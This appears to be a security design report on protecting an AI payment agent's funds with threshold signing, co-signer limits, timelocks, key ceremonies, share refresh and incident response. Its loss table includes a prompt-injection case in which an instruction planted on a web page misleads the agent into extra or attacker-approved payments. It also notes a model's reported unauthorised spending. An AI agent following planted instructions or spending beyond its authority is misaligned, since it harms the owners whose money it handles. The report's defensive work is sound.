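- The *agent's account* holds $50,000 under a 2-of-3 threshold key, with one share each for the agent, the co-signer and an offline recovery holder. The co-signer allows payments only to listed recipients, up to $1,000 each, $5,000 in any hour and $10,000 in any day.

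If the agent spends its full $10,000 a day, the reserve lasts 25 days, so the treasury's owners have to approve a transfer about once a month. Collecting signatures may take a day and the delay takes two more, so they should start at least a week before the reserve runs out.

The table shows the most that could leave the accounts in each of four failures. Staff respond within 3 hours on a working day. If an attack starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody is on duty, they respond at 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later.

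| Failure | Loss in 3 hours | Loss in 62 hours | Protection that acts | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | $0 to a new address, $10,000 to a listed one | $0 or $30,000 | Recipient list and daily limit | The agent cannot edit the list |
| Captured agent host | $10,000 | $30,000 | The co-signer's limits | Nothing on the host gives access to the co-signer, and its signing software is sound |
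| Captured co-signer | $0 alone, $50,000 with a misled agent | $0 or $200,000 | The agent's share, then the reserve's delay | The recovery share is out of the attacker's reach |
| Three deceived human signers | $0 | $9.95 million | The 48-hour delay | Someone else reads the queue and cancels in time |

The co-signer rejects payments to any new address, but an attacker can still plant an instruction that makes the agent pay a listed supplier for several extra invoices. A genuine supplier might return the overpayment, so the final loss could be smaller than the table shows.

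An attacker who takes over the agent's host can profit only through a listed recipient that he controls or can exploit, such as an exchange. If the list contains only real suppliers, he may gain nothing, unless the co-signer's software has a flaw like THORChain's.

The company should treat a captured co-signer as a threat to the whole balance, even though an attacker with only its one share cannot sign payments alone. He can block payments, and he also controls the check that would have refused a payment to his own address. He can therefore plant an instruction on a web page, wait for the agent to request the payment, and approve it.

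Writing the $10,000 daily limit into a smart account would reduce the three-hour loss in that case from $50,000 to $10,000. *Crossroads* recommends a similar backstop for its own system.

Of the four failures, only deceived signers can lose the company nearly all its funds. As at Bybit, attackers trick three owners into approving a transaction that hands over control of the account. Either of the other two owners can see it in the queue and cancel it, but on the unattended weekend the 48-hour delay ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone has looked. The attackers then control the treasury and, through it, the reserve. The company needs someone to check the queue every day. A 72-hour delay would also cover this weekend, leaving ten hours on Monday to cancel the transaction, but it would not cover a long holiday. The reserve should have its own delay on rule changes, so that the company does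 not lose it at the same time as the treasury.

If attackers steal three owners' keys, cancelling only delays the theft. With a guard like Optimism's, the third cancellation in a row needs three signatures, and only two honest owners remain. Those two would have to move the money to a recovery address chosen in advance before the attackers' next attempt succeeds.

### How automatic refills raise the loss

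The reserve cannot distinguish an account emptied by theft from one emptied by ordinary bills, so it refills the account in either case.

Suppose the attacker has captured the co-signer, misled the agent, and taken $50,000. If no refill was already waiting, the first arrives six hours later, and another follows each day. After *T* hours, where *T* is at least 6, the number of refills is

1 + ⌊(*T* − 6)/24⌋

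where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The attacker takes each refill as it arrives, until the reserve is empty.

| Time until someone stops the refills | Total loss with $50,000 refills | Total loss with $10,000 refills |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 hours | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| 62 hours | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| 102 hours | $300,000 | $100,000 |

A refill should therefore match what the agent spends in a day rather than the size of its account. Another option is to have a person approve each refill. If the agent spends $10,000 a day, a $50,000 refill lasts five days, so approving refills takes little work, and the loss stays at $50,000 unless the attacker also deceives the approver.

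Refills matter much less while the co-signer's daily limit still works. At $10,000 a day, the total doesn't pass $50,000 until the sixth day. By then, someone reconciling payments with invoices should have noticed.

### A trader, a bill payer and a monthly treasury

A high-frequency trader needs more money on hand and a faster signer. Suppose it trades with $500,000 and signs 20 orders a second. At 5.4 presignatures a second, CGGMP21 would take more than five hours to build a stock of 100,000, and trading would use it up in just under two hours, even with new presignatures being added. DKLs could keep up at its measured rate. To keep the delay low, the co-signer should be near the agent, but in a separate cloud account with different administrators.

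Some products sign faster by moving the key closer to the software that uses it. Privy quotes 5 ms for signing on the user's device, where its software briefly rebuilds the key. Turnkey recommends signing outside its enclaves only when speed is critical and the developer can manage the risk. If the trader's server holds a whole key, that key should be a session key that can trade on approved exchanges but not withdraw funds. The $10,000 daily cap on spending becomes a cap on trading losses, and refills need a person's approval. On Ethereum, which adds a block about every 12 seconds, saving 50 ms will rarely justify weaker protection.

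For an agent that only pays bills, even MetaMask's five-second delay would be acceptable. The company can queue each day's invoices for 24 hours and have someone check them against its records. It can then fund the agent's account with just enough to pay the approved bills. If those come to $10,000 a day, the company can lose only $10,000 before the next transfer, even if the co-signer is compromised and the agent is misled.

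Network fees matter only when payments are tiny. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) measured a cost of $0.00072 for a token payment on Base in November 2026, and $0.00090 with a contract that ties the payment to the buyer's instructions. These costs are negligible on a $990 invoice, but they are 13% and 16% of the study's median payment of $0.0055, so an agent that buys weather data one request at a time should combine its payments.

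A treasury that moves money once a month doesn't need an agent's account or a reserve. The agent can propose transfers without holding a key, and the whole $10 million can stay in the 3-of-5 account with a one-week delay. Each owner's key can be in a hardware wallet or an ordinary HSM, and signing speed doesn't matter. The remaining danger is that signers could be deceived, so the company should focus on independent software for checking transactions and on having someone read the queue.

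### When another layer adds little

The three accounts limit losses only if one break-in can't defeat several protections at once. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026), a company's description of its own wallet, acknowledges that the benefit of MPC depends on how independent the participants are. To judge an extra layer, the operator can list the smallest set of people, companies and accounts that an attacker would have to compromise, first without the layer and then with it. If the set is the same, the layer doesn't protect against theft, though it may still help during an outage.

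Running the agent and the co-signer in one AWS account can expose both key shares to the same administrator and leave the company's staff unable to sign in an emergency. AWS's *Request quotas* gives a default limit of 1,000 elliptic-curve operations a second, shared by everything in the account and region. If the staff's emergency key is there too, a captured agent could use up the limit and prevent the staff from getting a signature to pause the reserve. Using a separate account avoids this, because AWS counts each request against the account that makes it.

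Two suppliers can also depend on the same cloud. AWS describes how Turnkey built its key system on Nitro enclaves, and Privy's enclaves use Nitro too. A company that keeps Privy as a backup for Turnkey is protected if Turnkey goes out of business, but both services could stop in a large AWS outage.

The dependency may also be in the hardware. According to BlockSec, Fireblocks spreads key shares across SGX enclaves in several clouds. A rogue administrator in one cloud then gets only one share, but a flaw in SGX could expose them all. *Crossroads* suggests mixing Intel, AMD and AWS enclaves, which helps against a flaw in one maker's product but less against the memory attacks of 2025, which affected both Intel and AMD. An attacker would still need physical access in several places.

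People can share a dependency without noticing it, for example if one assistant sets up all five owners' devices. BlockSec recommends choosing signers from different places, roles and legal entities, and keeping a backup interface, block explorer and blockchain connection in case the usual ones fail. Lists of approved recipients need the same scrutiny, because if the co-signer and the smart account both copy theirs from one supplier database, a false entry gets past both.

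Each service that a payment depends on adds downtime. Turnkey advertises 99.9% uptime, which allows almost nine hours of outage a year. If the agent's server and the co-signer each have 99.9% uptime and fail independently, payments stop for about 17.5 hours a year. This is a minor nuisance for an agent that pays bills, but an agent that trades may be unable to close a losing position.

An outage is most dangerous while a malicious transaction is waiting out its timelock. If the company's monitoring runs in the same cloud as the agent, both may stop, but the timelock on the blockchain keeps counting down. The monitoring should therefore run with a different provider, and the staff need a way to cancel transactions that doesn't depend on the failed cloud.

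## Running and repairing the signing system

Before the weather-data company moves $10 million into its three accounts, it has to create five owner keys for the treasury and three key shares for the agent's account, and check that they all work. It also has to plan what to do if someone loses a key, steals one or takes over the agent. Published guidance covers most of this, but little of it binds a company that only spends its own money.

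VARA, Dubai's regulator for virtual assets, comes closest to making such rules compulsory, but only for the firms it licenses. It expects them to test their backups regularly and keep logs for at least a year. The CryptoCurrency Security Standard (CCSS), published by the industry consortium C4, is voluntary. Its current version dates from December 2024, according to C4's *CryptoCurrency Security Standard (CCSS) Updated to Version 9.0* (2024). The *SFC*, a checklist for multisig accounts from the Security Alliance (SEAL), a group of blockchain security specialists, is also voluntary. SEAL's *Starting Auditor Accreditations and Protocol Assessments* describes the related certification as only now leaving its pilot phase.

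These documents differ in places. SEAL accepts a quorum of half the signers, while VARA expects more than half for high-value operations. Bybit's three signatures out of six would meet SEAL's standard but not VARA's, and Drift's two out of five would meet neither. BlockSec advises that an agent should only propose transfers and that a person should approve each one, which would require the company's signers to approve all 200 daily payments again.

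NIST has no standard for threshold signing yet. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites researchers to submit protocols for public study. By October 2026, NIST had collected 60 preliminary descriptions in three rounds, including FROST and a DKLs protocol, but had not set deadlines for the full submissions. For ECDSA, the call lists parameters using the P-256, P-384 and P-521 curves, but not secp256k1, the curve Ethereum uses. A supplier's claim that its threshold signing for Ethereum is "NIST-approved" is therefore false.

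### The key ceremony

A key ceremony is a scripted meeting at which people create or use important keys in front of witnesses. The best-documented ones protect the key at the top of the domain name system (DNS), which translates internet names into addresses. IANA, which runs them, usually holds four a year, according to its *Key Signing Ceremonies*. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) gives separate roles to an administrator, the people who control the safes, the officers who hold credentials, the holders of recovery shares, and internal and external witnesses. The HSMs stay in locked safes inside locked rooms, and CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) shows a script on which witnesses enter their initials and the time of each step.

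The weather-data company needs its five owners, someone to operate each of the three machines that will hold a share, an administrator to read out the script, and an outside witness to note every departure from it. They would go through these steps:

1. *Check the equipment.* The administrator compares the software's hash with the developer's published value. The hardware wallets should come directly from the manufacturer or an authorised reseller.

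2. *Create each key where it will be used.* Each owner creates a new key on their own hardware wallet and uses it for this account only. The agent's server, the co-signer and the recovery device run distributed key generation. All three are online for the ceremony, so the recovery holder can check its own share before going offline.

3. *Confirm who holds each key.* Each owner signs a message with the new key. *Multisig SOP*, a procedure published on an Ethereum notes site, also requires a video call when a signer changes keys, in case someone has taken over the signer's messaging account.

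4. *Read the accounts back from the ledger.* With software other than the wallet website, the administrator checks the owners, quorum, modules, guard and contract code. *Multisig SOP* warns that a compromised website could create an account with "shadow signers".

5. *Record the result.* The record should contain the completed script, software hashes, device serial numbers, public keys, addresses and backup locations, but no secrets.

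IANA publishes much of its record. *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the signing log and a copy of the signing computer's operating system. This openness is useful because the public has to trust the DNS key. But the company should keep its own record private, because thieves could use it to find the signers.

The company should not copy the CCSS rule for automated agents, because it lets an administrator hold the whole key, as a dealer does in threshold signing. Under the older version 8.1, which is in C4's *CCSS Details*, an administrator generates the agent's key on an offline computer, transfers it to the agent's machine and deletes the original. A company that wants a CCSS certificate should ask the auditor whether the current version accepts distributed key generation or a key generated inside an HSM.

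### Testing before the money arrives

The eMudhra case showed that unusable keys can remain in place after a key ceremony and two years of audits. The company should therefore put a few dollars in each account and try to spend them.

Testing the agent's account requires three payments, one for each pair of shares. The agent and the recovery device can sign together without the co-signer's policy, so the recovery device should go back offline immediately after its tests. In the treasury, each owner's key works independently, so two transactions can test all five keys, one signed by the first three owners and one by the last three. Both must wait 48 hours, and the owners can use that time to practise cancelling a third transaction.

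The company also has to test refusals. The agent requests one payment to an unlisted address and another for $1,001, and the co-signer should reject both. Finally, someone switches off the co-signer, restores its share from the backup on a new machine, and makes another payment. With an HSM, the equivalent test is to restore the key in a second device, compare the public keys, and sign with the restored key.

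### Backups

| Method | What to back up | How to recover | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSM | The wrapped key, with the wrapping key stored separately | Load both into another compatible HSM | The maker stops producing compatible devices |
| Threshold signing | Each share, encrypted by its holder | Load the share into a new machine | A thief finds enough backups in one place |
| Multisig | Each owner's recovery phrase, on paper or metal | Restore the key, or have the other owners replace it | Too many owners lose their keys before anyone acts |

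At the second and third of its three levels, CCSS requires backups of as many keys as a payment needs, which here means two of the agent's three shares and three of the treasury's five keys. Each backup must be stored away from the original, in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it. Backups of shares should also be stored away from each other.

Losing a treasury owner's key matters less, because the other owners can replace it if three keys still work. A recovery phrase protects against losing several keys at once, but it is also another copy that a thief could find. SEAL therefore forbids photographs and digital copies of the phrase.

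An HSM backup can depend on one supplier, as the DNS key shows. According to a notice reproduced in *DNS Security and Key Ceremonies*, the operators learned in April 2023 that the maker of their HSMs was leaving the business. The devices could not export a private key to another maker's product. A NOG.fi timeline records that the operators abandoned a key they had generated in 2023, generated another in 2024, and planned to start using it on 11 October 2026. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) says the new HSMs come from Thales.

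If an agent's key were stuck in such a device, the company would have to switch to a new address, unless a smart account held the funds.

A co-signer restored from last night's backup has no record of today's payments and might allow another $10,000. It should treat the day's limit as already spent and delete any presignatures in the backup.

### Refreshing the shares

Share refresh gives every party a new share of the same key. In the earlier example modulo 11, the shares 10, 2 and 5 lay on the line 7 + 3*z*. To refresh them, each party chooses a random line through zero and sends every other party one point on it. If the lines are 5*z*, 9*z* and *z*, they add up to 15*z*, which is 4*z* modulo 11.

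| | Party 1, the agent | Party 2, the recovery holder | Party 3, the co-signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Added in the refresh | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| New share | 3 | 10 | 6 |

The new shares lie on 7 + 7*z*. The key is still 7, so the public key and the address stay the same.

Suppose a thief steals the agent's old share, 10, before the refresh and the co-signer's new share, 6, after it. With the weights 7 and 5, he gets 7·10 + 5·6 = 100, which is 1 modulo 11, but the correct key is 7. If he had stolen both old shares, they would still give him 7 after the refresh, and the account would still accept that key.

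Suppose each share has a 1% chance of leaking unnoticed in any month, independently of the others. Without a refresh, the chance that at least two of the three leak within a year is about 3.6%. With a monthly refresh, the thief needs two shares from the same month, and the chance falls to about 0.36%. The lower figure assumes that the thief loses access at each refresh. Malware still on the server can read the new share too, so the company has to rebuild the machine before refreshing the shares.

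The parties also have to delete their old shares, including the backups. If two old backups survive in cloud storage, anyone who finds both can reconstruct the key. But a party that deletes its old share too early can lock the account, because old and new shares don't work together. Each party should keep both its old and new shares until every party has confirmed the refresh and the new shares have produced test signatures.

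The offline recovery holder is easy to leave out of a refresh. If the agent and the co-signer refresh their shares without it, its old share of 2 and the agent's new share of 3 combine to give 2·3 − 2 = 4 instead of the key, 7. The company might not discover this until it needs the recovery share.

Brandão and Peralta call an attacker who takes over one party after another "mobile". They require each submission to NIST to discuss how its protocol could recover from such an attacker, for instance by resharing the secret, but they don't require the protocol to include a recovery mechanism. A buyer should therefore ask for a demonstration of share refresh even if the protocol was submitted to NIST.

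### Changing the key or the address

| What happened | Repair | Does the address change? |
|---|---|---|
| One key share may have leaked | Rebuild its machine and refresh all shares | No |
| Two shares from the same period may have leaked | Create a new key and move the funds | Yes, for an ordinary account |
| A thief has the agent's HSM login | Cancel the login and issue another | No |
| A copy of an HSM key exists, or the key is predictable | Create a new key | Yes, unless a smart account can authorise the new key |
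| A treasury owner's key may have leaked | The other owners replace it | No on Ethereum, yes on Bitcoin |

After the agent moves to a new address, suppliers may still send refunds to the old one, where a thief can take them. In the $10 million design, the reserve also can't pay the new address until the treasury changes the reserve's rules, which takes at least 48 hours. The company could avoid this delay by creating a standby key at the ceremony and including its address in the rules from the start.

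Safe describes two schools of thought on whether to replace signers' keys on a schedule. Scheduled replacement limits how long an undetected thief can use a stolen key, and it can delay an attacker, as Drift's change of multisig did for a few days. But each replacement is an administrative transaction that an attacker can imitate. For a treasury with 48-hour delays, it seems enough to check every quarter that each owner still controls their key, as SEAL requires, and to replace keys when there is a reason.

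### Revoking an agent

Suppose the co-signer refuses six payments to unknown addresses within a minute. Patka's *Runbook* recommends confirming a compromise before doing anything else, while erring on the side of caution. SEAL's *Emergency Procedures* recommends first halting all non-emergency transactions. For an agent, halting first makes more sense, because the company can resume payments later but can't recall those already sent.

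1. *Stop new signatures.* The co-signer rejects everything from the agent, and the staff on duty pause the reserve. With an HSM, the operator cancels the agent's login and open sessions.

2. *Withdraw permissions.* The owner revokes the agent's session keys and delegations. Cancelling a token approval takes a transaction from the account itself, so the co-signer can't simply refuse all requests. The company needs an emergency rule under which the co-signer and the recovery holder can cancel approvals or send funds to a recovery address, and do nothing else.

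3. *Cancel queued and signed transactions.* The cancellers clear the timelocks. On an ordinary account, the operator uses up the nonce of each outstanding transaction. In a Safe account that has reached nonce 50, a signature for nonce 60 becomes usable after ten more transactions. Replacing the owner who gave it voids it sooner.

4. *Move the funds if someone may have the key.* In that case this step comes first, since the thief needs no further help from the signers. The tokens should go before the ether, which pays the fees.

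5. *Keep the evidence.* The staff copy the agent's disk, memory and conversation history before rebuilding the server, and save the logs of the signer, policy engine and cloud account. The signer's log may be the only record of a signed permit that nobody has yet submitted.

6. *Restart separately.* The agent gets a new server, new credentials and a small balance, after people have found the cause.

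Recommended periods for keeping records vary widely. SEAL requires three years for transaction records, and VARA requires at least one year for logs. Stacks' *Best Practices for Running a sBTC Signer*, a guide for operators of a Bitcoin-related service, requires at least 90 days. OpenAI discovered its model's unauthorised spending 91 days after it happened, so a company that kept its logs for only 90 days would already have deleted the evidence.

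### What can happen automatically

Software can safely carry out step 1, revoke session keys, and cancel the agent's own queued payments, because these actions only reduce the agent's power. It can also move funds if the contract allows transfers only to the recovery address. A person should decide when to restart.

An automatic stop is worth having only if it saves more than its false alarms cost. Suppose a stop would save $20,000 in a real attack, and the company expects one attack every four years. The stop is then worth $5,000 a year. If each false alarm costs a bill-paying agent's operator $100 in staff time, the company can afford about one a week. If a trading agent loses $2,000 per false alarm because it can't close its positions, the company can afford only two a year.

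A weak signal can trigger a milder response, such as sending the next payments to a person for approval. The trader's stop can still allow trades that reduce its positions, within its loss budget. Otherwise, an attacker who can't steal anything could deliberately trigger false alarms and profit while the agent is stopped.

Keeping emergency powers available also creates a risk, because someone can steal or misuse them. *Legitimate Overrides*, a paper on emergency intervention in blockchain systems, works out when limited delegated powers are better than either no powers or unlimited discretion. It leaves open how to measure the drawbacks of keeping these powers when there is no emergency.

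### What to monitor

| Signal | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed signing rounds | A faulty machine, or an attack like the one on THORChain | Stop signing and identify the machine |
| A rise in refused requests | A misdirected agent, or a thief testing the limits | Stop the agent and read its recent inputs |
| Any policy change | Planned work, or an intruder with administrator rights | Phone the person who approved it |
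| A new action in a timelock | A large payment, or an attempted theft | Compare it with the company's own records |
| A first payment to a recipient | A new supplier, or a false entry in the supplier database | Check the invoice and the address |
| A signature with no matching payment request | Someone else using the agent's login | Cancel the login |
| A ledger transaction with no matching signature in the logs | Someone else has the key, or has tampered with the logs | Move the funds |

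The last signal is the most serious, because stopping the company's signers would not stop the thief. Detecting it requires a program that continuously compares the ledger with the signers' logs. Neither the agent nor the signers' administrators should have access to that program or its copies of the logs.

*Multisig SOP* rates a proposed configuration change as critical and an ordinary proposal as medium. The transaction that emptied Bybit's account looked like an ordinary transfer, so it might have received too little attention under this ranking. The treasury makes only about one transfer a month, so it is practical to treat every proposal as critical.

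SEAL also recommends an alert when the accounts that submit transactions run low on funds. A canceller without enough ether to pay the transaction fee can't stop a pending theft, even after noticing it.

### Drills and outages

SEAL requires an emergency drill at least once a year and a quarterly test of whether enough signers respond. In a useful drill, someone queues a small unexpected payment without warning the staff. The company separately times how long staff take to notice the payment, decide what to do and cancel it. It then compares the total with the shortest delay it relies on, and repeats the drill on a weekend.

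SEAL calls for emergency signers to respond in under two hours, while *Multisig SOP* allows 24. Either response time could fit within the treasury's 48-hour delay, but 24 hours would be too late for the reserve's six-hour wait. The staff on duty must therefore be able to pause the reserve without the owners.

Three outages deserve their own drills:

- *A missing signer.* For the most urgent class of account, SEAL wants a departing signer removed within 48 to 72 hours. The treasury's guard uses up 48 of those, so the owners have at most a day to collect three signatures. They should also practise doing it without travelling. NOG.fi's timeline shows that preparations for a new DNS key stalled in 2020 and 2021 because the people who had to attend could not travel during the pandemic.

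- *A failed supplier.* The company tries to sign a payment and restore a share without the supplier's website or staff, and records how long this takes. When replacing a supplier, it should keep a way back. Verisign, which manages another DNS key, lost the same HSM supplier as IANA. Verisign's *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* describes its plan for changing to Thales on 1 July 2025, which included keeping the previous key published for longer than usual in case the change failed.

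- *A lost cloud region.* The staff start the agent and its share in another region and measure the time to the first successful payment. They must first make sure that the old copy cannot come back, because two running copies could pay the same invoice twice or use the same presignature. In the same drill, someone cancels a treasury transaction from a computer that doesn't depend on the failed cloud.
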